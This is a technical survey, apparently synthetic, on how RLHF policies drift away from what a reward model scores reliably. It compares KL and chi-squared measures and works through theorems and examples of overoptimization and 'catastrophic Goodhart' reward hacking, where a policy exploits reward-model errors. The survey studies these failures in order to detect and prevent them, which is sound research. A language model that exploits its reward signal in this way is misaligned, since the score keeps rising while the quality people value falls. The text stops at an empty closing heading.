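# Measuring policy drift relative to what a reward model can represent

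## Reward models, policy drift and the limits of a reliable score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. An optimizer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Training uses the reward model's scores because people cannot score every response that a training run produces.

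As training goes on, the language model's responses come to differ from the ones engineers used to fit the reward model. The score may then keep rising while the quality that people would report falls, a pattern known as overoptimization. To judge when that point is near, engineers usually measure how far the language model has moved from its starting point, most often with KL divergence. This measure counts every change in the text, including changes that don't affect the reward model's score. Researchers have proposed other measures that count only changes the reward model can represent, but whether engineers can use any of them to decide when to stop trusting the score is an open question.

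### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Training usually starts from a model already tuned on example answers. That model produces two responses to a prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and many such pairs make up the preference data.

To turn choices into scores, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

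$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. When the scores differ by 3 points, the higher-scoring response has about a 95% chance. Fitting the model means finding the reward function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the default reward model as a language model with a small added linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token. This state, $\phi(x,y)$, is a list of numbers called features, and the score is their weighted sum, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With the features held fixed,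 the Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, training also changes how the network computes the features, but this is fixed once training ends, and two responses with the same features then get the same score whatever their wording.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and anyone comparing them with true quality has to choose one first.

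Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model from which fine-tuning starts, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The main purpose of the penalty, write Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=0.05$, the default that Ackermann and colleagues used, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Real training stops well short of this solution, but the direction of travel is clear, and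 a small scoring mistake in a rare kind of response is enough to attract the policy.

### Three ways to count movement

The density ratio of a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old distribution. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over responses from the new policy. Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio over the same responses, minus one.

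Because of its logarithm, KL divergence is much less sensitive to large density ratios than chi-squared divergence is. If the old policy gives a response one time in a million and the new policy gives it one time in a hundred, with everything else scaled down proportionally, that response's density ratio is 10,000. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Limiting KL divergence therefore doesn't bound individual density ratios, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes about its own KL constraint.

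KL is popular partly because it is easy to estimate. Engineers sample a response from the current policy, compute its log-probability under the current and reference models, and subtract. They need no human labels or reward model, but ignoring the reward model is also the weakness that motivates the alternatives. For example, a policy that switches from British to American spelling in every answer may have a large KL even though its reward features barely change.

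### Perfect on the data and wrong on the output

Suppose that the quality of a summary depends only on its number of sentences, $n$, and that its true reward is $6n-n^2$, which peaks at three sentences. The starting model writes summaries of one or two sentences, so annotators compare only those lengths. The reward model has one feature, $n$, and one weight. Two-sentence summaries are better by 3 points, and annotators pick them about 95% of the time. With enough comparisons, the fitted weight is 3. If we add a constant so that the score equals the true reward at one sentence, the score is $3n+2$.

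| Sentences | True reward | Reward model's score | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Reward error here is the score minus the true reward. The reward model makes no mistakes on its own data, but its score rises with every added sentence, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward longer summaries. The first step, to three sentences, is a real improvement, but after that the score keeps rising to 20 while the true reward falls to 0. Even a million more comparisons between one-sentence and two-sentence summaries would not have changed this. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. Here the policy gets better at the task defined by the reward model, but that task is the wrong one.

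The reliable region is the set of policies under which the average reward error, or the rate of wrongly ranked pairs, stays below a stated tolerance. Its edge depends on which criterion is used. A policy that writes only three-sentence summaries has an average error of 2 points, so it lies outside the region when the tolerance is 1, even though it is the best policy. For a policy that mixes two- and three-sentence summaries, the reward model ranks every pair correctly, so the policy lies inside the region by the ranking criterion. Growing error, wrong rankings and falling true reward are different events that can occur at different times, so anyone who claims to predict "failure" has to specify which one they mean.

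Ackermann and colleagues found the same result in a simulation where the policy had more freedom to move. The policy chose points in a two-dimensional square, the true reward was a surface with many bumps, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy well. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

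### Two sources of reward error

The summary example fails because no single weight on $n$ produces a curve that turns downward. The reward class is the set of functions that a reward model's architecture can express, and here it contains only straight lines. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), like much theoretical work, assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class. Ackermann and colleagues hold that human reward generally lies outside it.

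When the true reward lies outside the class, the best available approximation depends on which responses it is fitted to. The best weight is $+3$ for summaries of one and two sentences, but $-5$ for a policy that writes five and six sentences. Ackermann and colleagues state the general version: the parameters that minimize expected loss on the starting policy's responses do no better on the current policy's responses than parameters chosen for the current policy, and usually do worse. Unlimited preference data from the starting policy does not close the gap. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification.

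Suppose the reward model has a second feature, $n^2$, with weights $a$ on $n$ and $b$ on $n^2$. It can now represent the true reward, $a=6$ and $b=-1$. But comparisons between one- and two-sentence summaries establish only that $a+3b=3$. The true weights satisfy this equation, and so do $a=3$ and $b=0$, which give the earlier linear reward. This time the problem is missing data, and comparisons between two- and three-sentence summaries would fix it.

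Liu and colleagues give the general formula behind this. A comparison whose two responses differ in features by $\Delta\phi$ adds

$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

to the information about the weights, where $\sigma$ is the predicted preference probability. If the training pairs hardly differ in some direction of feature space, the data say little about the weight in that direction. The resulting uncertainty in the score then grows with the distance the policy travels that way.

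Anyone with the training features can detect a shortage of data by computing which directions the comparisons left undetermined and checking whether the policy is moving in them. This check may not reveal that the true reward lies outside the reward model's class. Suppose people care whether a cited source exists, but the features carry no information about it. The policy can then start inventing sources without moving in feature space, and a drift measure that ignores everything the reward model cannot represent will miss the change. Ignoring such changes is harmless under realizability, the assumption that the true reward lies in the class. That is why the assumption matters so much to theories of restricted coverage, which count only errors that functions in the reward class could make.

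The remedies can also work against each other. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. This addresses the misspecification but makes the fit depend on fewer pairs, and their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. In their language-model experiments, they flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. This leaves very little of the theoretical correction for most pairs, so it is hard to say how much the correction contributes to the method's success.

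### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Policy drift can only be measured against a baseline. The reward-training distribution $\mu$ is the distribution of responses that engineers used to fit the reward model. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ anchors the KL penalty. The current policy $\pi$ is the model at the current training step.

In the textbook pipeline, $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same because annotators compare responses from the model that later serves as the reference, but in practice they often differ. PRISM, a public preference dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, contains responses from 21 language models. The reference can also change. Lambert notes that engineers sometimes use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as the reference.

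The quantity that bears on the reward model's accuracy is distance from $\mu$, and the quantity on the training dashboard is distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The definition of KL ties them together:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

At the first step of training, the measured KL from the reference policy is zero, however far the policy is from the reward model's training data. The policy can therefore start outside the region where the reward model is reliable without showing any drift. During training, KL from the reference can also rise while the policy gets closer to the reward model's data. This happens if the preference data came from stronger models and the policy learns to write like them.

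A three-response example in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows how much damage the mismatch can do. The reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between responses $a$ and $b$, with very little left for $c$. Annotators, who disagree among themselves, compared the three in very different proportions, and the fitted reward ranks $b$ above $a$. The KL limit is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is just enough for the policy to double the probability of one response. With almost no drift, the policy doubles $b$, although $a$ would have given users exponentially more utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the damage to the mismatch. For a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, they prove that in a representative regime the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the trained policy's utility grows in proportion to a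 bound on the log density ratio between the distribution of compared responses, $\mu$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When these two distributions coincide, the ratio is as small as it can be, up to a constant.

Experiments also support this, though less cleanly. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained one starting policy against 17 reward models. Among reward models that matched the policy, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different base model, or when its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. The mismatch in base model had the stronger effect, but a different base model also has different features, so the distribution of responses may not account for the whole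 effect. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a reward model on responses from the policy they meant to improve. The policy's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, compared with 41.3% using a much larger off-the-shelf model as judge and 36.0% using the scalar reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

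### What a predictor would have to do

Prediction is the most demanding of the several uses a drift measure could have. To count as a predictor, a measure should first be computable without new labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures reliability directly by comparing the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from a training run. This is an excellent check, but anyone who can run it throughout training doesn't need a forecast. Some signals are easier to obtain because they need no human labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning, recommends tracking two of these, the distribution of scores and the disagreement among verifiers, as the policy drifts.

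One threshold should also hold across runs and training methods. If engineers can find the limit only by running each new setup until it fails, they can't use it to predict failure. KL is known to have difficulty meeting this requirement because reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The same KL value can therefore mean different things under the two methods.

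A measure of policy drift has to give warning before the true reward falls. Nearly anything that grows during training, including the step count, will be high by the time a run goes wrong, so the measure is useful only if it adds information that simple indicators of training progress don't provide.

A drift measure must also avoid false alarms, because policies can drift a long way without harm. In the run from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy's answers changed and grew longer over 100 steps, yet the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. An alarm triggered by change alone would have stopped a healthy run. The run was short, though, and 57% of its groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left the policy little signal to exploit. A study of only failed runs cannot show how often a measure would raise false alarms on runs like this one.

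Theorists bound the worst case using coverage coefficients, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes as measures of the quality of the data that the reference policy collects. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a typical guarantee. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Here $C$ is a coverage coefficient for all policies within a KL distance of $2R'/\beta$ of the reference, and $R'$ is the largest score the reward model gives. With scores between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that distance is 40. Policies that far away can differ greatly from the reference, so $C$ may be too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Even a tight bound would only limit how bad the outcome could be. Two runs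 with the same bound can have very different outcomes, and the bound doesn't predict when either outcome would occur.

A measure can also work well as a training penalty without predicting anything. Engineers judge a penalty by the final policy. Each time they refit the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues moved the anchor of the KL penalty from the starting model to the latest policy. They also tested the new anchor alone, with the original reward model. In a single summarization run, scored by a larger reward model instead of people, the new anchor alone increased the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The new anchor evidently improved training, but the comparison did not test whether KL from either anchor would have predicted a decline.

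## Theory: what density ratios guarantee and where they mislead

A small KL or chi-squared divergence limits how much the average reward error can change for any reward model whose errors on the old distribution meet certain conditions. Nobody can fully check those conditions without knowing the true reward, and a limit that covers every possible error is often too loose to be useful.

### Two bounds on the change in average error

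Let $\delta(y)$ be the reward error on response $y$, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ be the density ratio between the current policy and the reward-training distribution. (The formulas omit the prompt for brevity.) An average under $\pi$ is an average under $\mu$ with each response weighted by $w$, and $w$ itself averages 1 under $\mu$. If $\bar\delta$ is the average error under $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta]-\bar\delta=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(w-1)(\delta-\bar\delta)\big].$$

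By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The root mean square of $w-1$ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and that of $\delta-\bar\delta$ is the standard deviation of the error. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta]-\bar\delta\big|\le \mathrm{SD}_{\mu}(\delta)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the training responses and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the average error can change by at most 1 point.

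The KL bound starts from an inequality that holds for any function $F$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[F]\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{F}\big].$$

Setting $F=\lambda(\delta-\bar\delta)$ for a positive number $\lambda$ turns this into a statement about reward error, but the last term is finite only if very large errors are very rare. The usual assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, which means that $\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^{\lambda(\delta-\bar\delta)}]\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing by $\lambda$ leaves $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$ on the right. This is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

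$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta]-\bar\delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

An error confined to an interval of width $b$ always satisfies the assumption with $\sigma=b/2$.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the same inequality to the reward model's score instead of its error. Earlier experiments had found that the score rises roughly with the square root of KL, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling. Mroueh proved that no training method can exceed this rate when the scores of reference responses are sub-Gaussian. The limit is the same whether the reward model is perfect or badly flawed, so a score that follows the square-root curve is no evidence that the improvement is real.

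### A rare response with a large error

Suppose that a certain kind of response had a probability of one in a billion under $\mu$, and the new policy produces it 1% of the time. All other responses become slightly less likely in proportion. The density ratio for the rare response is ten million, and the KL divergence is

$$0.01\log(10^7)+0.99\log(0.99)\approx0.161-0.010=0.151.$$

The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. For comparison, Mroueh shows that best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$ and a chi-squared divergence of at most $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. Both bounds are exact in the idealized case the table assumes, where scores are distributed continuously over their range, with no ties or gaps.

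| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of probability on a one-in-a-billion response | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Best of 1,000 samples | 5.9 | 499 |

The two measures rank these policies in opposite orders. Best-of-1,000 has moved about 39 times as far as the other policy by KL, but only 1/200 as far by chi-squared.

Suppose the reward model overrates the rare response by 100 points and is correct about everything else. The average error rises by 1 point, because the policy gives that response one time in a hundred. Under $\mu$ the error has a standard deviation of only 0.00316, and multiplying this by the square root of 100,000 gives 1 point, so the chi-squared bound is exact. The KL bound also holds, but it is looser, at 8.5 points, because the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 15.5 points, nearly five thousand times the standard deviation.

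In practice, nobody would know that $\sigma$ is 15.5. An engineer who used the standard deviation instead would calculate a maximum change of 0.0017 points, almost 600 times too small. Even the standard deviation is hard to measure, since a million labelled responses from $\mu$ would have a 99.9% chance of including none of the rare kind. The measured spread would then be zero, and both formulas would wrongly rule out any change. Chi-squared still has the advantage that a value of 100,000 looks alarming, whereas a KL of 0.15 looks like the first few steps of an ordinary training run.

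The same gap weakens the training penalty. With $\beta=0.05$, a KL of 0.151 gives a penalty of 0.0076 points, while the policy gains a full point of score that corresponds to nothing people value.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The KL bound fails when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

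Their proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and scaling up the probabilities of all responses that score above $t$ until they total $c/t$, where $c$ is the desired gain. The average score rises by roughly $c$ or more, because each of these responses scores above $t$. The KL divergence from the old policy is about $(c/t)\log(1/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the old probability of scoring above $t$. With heavy tails, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

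As an illustration, let the probability of an error above $t$ be $t^{-3}$, and let $c=10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Old probability above $t$ | New probability above $t$ | Rise in average error | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The policy in the second row cheats less often than the one in the first, but its error is larger each time it does. The average error rises by the same amount in both rows, while KL is 500 times smaller in the second row and chi-squared is 1,000 times larger.

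A language model chooses one token at a time, but Kwa and colleagues show that it can reproduce this reweighting of complete responses exactly. They then consider a true reward with light tails, whose average cannot change much when KL is near zero. The score can then grow without limit while the true reward ends no higher than it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It differs from overoptimization, where the true reward falls.

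Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy under a KL penalty reaches an arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong requirement, and they show that the result can fail without it. In their example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 where the true reward lies between $-1$ and 1, and zero elsewhere. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a response that scores above 10 almost certainly has a mediocre true reward and a huge error, because a true reward of 10 is far rarer than an error of that size. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields responses with a true reward of at most about 1.

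How much this matters in practice depends on whether training finds the extreme responses. The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but an optimizer may reach a different policy that scores just as well. A reward model with a finite input length also has a highest possible score, so its scores can be only approximately heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found the scores of two open reward models consistent with light tails, and the strangest high-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of 13.35 nats from the reference policy. Limiting KL constrains a policy quite well when each exploit is one exact string of unlikely tokens, but much less well when the exploit is a broad kind of answer that the reference policy gives occasionally.

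Capping the score removes the heavy tail but can also remove real information. In stock trading, for example, large gains and losses matter, but a clipped reward gives an agent no incentive to account for the largest ones.

Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. KL is the limit at order 1, and at order 2 the divergence equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They prove that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 at a fixed value keeps the rise in score finite for a class of heavy tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1. The $t^{-3}$ tail in the table is heavier than any in that class, but its variance is finite, so the chi-squared bound still applies.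 If the variance is infinite, the chi-squared bound doesn't limit the rise in score either.

### Why chi-squared gives guarantees that KL does not

*Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns errors that could occur. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* considers a more ordinary situation, in which the reward class contains the true reward but the preference data are too limited to identify it. One of its lemmas is a version of the chi-squared bound for score differences. If the learned reward predicts the difference between two reference responses with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, then its average error in comparing a response from $\pi$ with one from the reference policy is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes uncertainty, since it grows with the reward model's possible error.

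A KL penalty discourages large density ratios too weakly. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under this penalty can make a response up to $e^{20}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the penalty lowers this limit to $1+1/\beta=21$.

The paper's example of this effect has four responses, called safe, good, bad and filler. The reference policy gives the safe response half of the time and the filler response almost all of the rest. Good and bad each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. The true reward is 0.5 for safe, 1 for good, and 0 for bad and filler. The probability that neither good nor bad appears in the data doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. When neither appears, the fitted reward model may assign a reward of 1 to bad and 0 to good.

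With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalized policy gives the bad response about 96% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With the same wrong reward model and the added chi-squared term, the policy gives the bad response 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99.4% of the time, and it earns 0.50.

A larger $\beta$ would fix the KL policy in this case. At $\beta=0.2$, it gives the safe response 91% of the time and earns 0.46. But the paper argues that a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also limits real improvements. A more elaborate version of the example shows that no $\beta$ avoids both problems, and that even with the best $\beta$, the KL policy's shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly as data accumulate.

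The general result is called a single-policy guarantee. Take any comparison policy $\pi^*$ and define its coverage coefficient as $C=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With a suitable $\beta$, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/p)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from and $p$ is the allowed probability of failure. The only coverage in this formula is that of $\pi^*$. For ordinary KL-based methods, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the learner might have picked. A learner with a single-policy guarantee can therefore compete with every policy the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly.

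The guarantee assumes realizability, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The best $\beta$ also depends on the coverage of a policy that nobody has identified yet. The theorem is a good reason to use a different penalty in a training run, but it does not provide a threshold for stopping one.

### Correlated proxies

A reward model may be wrong in ways that no amount of data would fix. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) handles this case by assuming only that the score and the true reward are correlated on the behaviour of a base policy. It describes behaviour by the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over whole episodes, with later steps weighted somewhat less.

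Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy that the optimizer sees, and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward of $\pi$ over its occupancy measure $d_\pi$. The base policy is $\pi_0$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $\tilde R$ on its behaviour. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

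The left side is the improvement in true reward, in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in the proxy, in units of the proxy's own standard deviation under that policy. The square root is a deduction for drift, and it disappears when the correlation is perfect. As $\rho$ falls, the factor $1/\rho$ grows, but so does the deduction, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest possible guarantee shrinks.

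The proof uses the earlier chi-squared bound. Once both rewards are standardized, the proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a residual with variance $1-\rho^2$ under the base policy. The bound limits the increase in the residual's mean to $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so any further increase in the proxy's mean must come from the true reward.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the guaranteed true gain is $(0.9-0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the policy needed a chi-squared divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound would be about $-0.38$, so the theorem could not rule out a loss.

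Positive guarantees are hard to obtain. At a given chi-squared divergence, no policy can raise the proxy by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the guarantee is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of that maximum. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, that fraction is 95%. For best-of-1,000 sampling with normally distributed scores, the proxy rises by about 3.2 standard deviations and the maximum is 22, so the guarantee is positive only when the correlation exceeds 0.989. For every imperfect correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee.

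The theorem still provides a safety rule, which is to choose the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. The base policy has a guarantee of exactly zero, so the chosen policy has a guarantee of at least zero and cannot be worse than the base policy. The rule requires estimating $\rho$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. This is done only once, unlike repeated labelling during training.

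*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tightens the bound by subtracting the squared proxy gain from the chi-squared divergence, because the drift that raised the proxy cannot also contribute to the worst-case error. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.38 to 0.46. However, algebra shows that both bounds become positive at the same point. The newer bound therefore guarantees larger improvements for policies that the original theorem already certified, but does not certify any additional policies.

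### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The theorem uses occupancy measures because a policy can stay close to the base policy at every step and still reach very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy does. Its action probabilities remain similar throughout, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

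The proof by Laidlaw and colleagues contains a simpler case. An agent nearly always starts in a good state, and one of its two actions moves it permanently to a bad state. The base policy takes that action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 2% of the time, so the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 nats. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, the agent's share of time in the good state falls from a half to a third. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, its average rises while the true reward falls. They generalize this to show that for any penalty built from an f-divergence between action probabilities, such as KL or chi-squared, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward than the base policy. In their experiments outside language models, occupancy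 penalties gave better results than action penalties.

For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the divergence between action distributions equals the divergence between occupancy measures if the whole answer counts as a single action. If each token counts as an action, the two still agree for KL when the token-level divergences are added up, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. They can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds long conversations, because its environment also responds. A modest change in how often the agent runs a risky command can greatly change which situations it faces later. Occupancy measures don't solve the heavy-tail problem, though. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL between occupancy measures.

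### The 2026 bound for reward shift and clipped KL

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bring these ideas closer to an actual training run. They compare the objective that engineers measure, which is the average score minus a sampled KL penalty, with the objective they want, which is the average true reward minus the exact penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Engineers often clip the log density ratio $\ell$ of each sample to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ so that a few extreme samples don't destabilize training. For a fixed policy, $n$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt, the gap between the two objectives is, with probability at least $1-p$, no larger than

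$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/p)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/p)}{2nK}}\right)+\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})}\;\sqrt{L}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big].$$

The first part is sampling error, which engineers can compute directly. With 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and 95% confidence, it is 0.14. The last part is the bias from clipping, which is $\beta$ times the average amount by which $|\ell|$ exceeds $\tau$. Engineers can estimate it from the log ratios they already record.

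The middle part of the bound contains the drift and follows from the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as before. $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, $D_\pi$ is the distribution the current policy produces, and $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. Tang and colleagues measure drift from the reward model's training data, including any change in the prompts. They show that the drift factor is at most the product of a factor for the prompts and a factor for the policy, so engineers can check whether the prompts or the policy has moved.

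Both factors in the middle part are hard to obtain. Calculating $L$ requires the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge preference labels typically don't reveal. Calculating the drift factor requires the probability of each response under whatever produced the preference data. Engineers can calculate this probability if the responses came from their own models, but usually not if they came from people or closed commercial systems.

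Even with all the probabilities available, a sample may give a poor estimate of chi-squared. Suppose the policy gives a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times, with a density ratio of 100 million. This adds 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence, but a batch of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it. It adds only about 0.002 to KL, which is one reason KL estimates are much steadier.

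Clipping makes the recorded KL even less sensitive to rare responses. In the one-in-a-billion example, the log ratio is 16.1, so clipping at 10 reduces the measured KL from 0.15 to 0.09. Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that minimizes their bound. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, that threshold would clip about 14% of the samples. Clipping this way may be sensible for estimating the training objective, but it removes much of the evidence of extreme drift.

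The bound can also become too large to be useful. Suppose the typical reward error on the training data is 0.1, so that $\sqrt{L}=0.1$. Once the chi-squared divergence reaches 99, the middle part of the bound equals 1, the largest error possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Best-of-200 sampling reaches this point. Beyond it, the bound is uninformative, although the reward model may still be working well.

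### Why the same measures overstate risk

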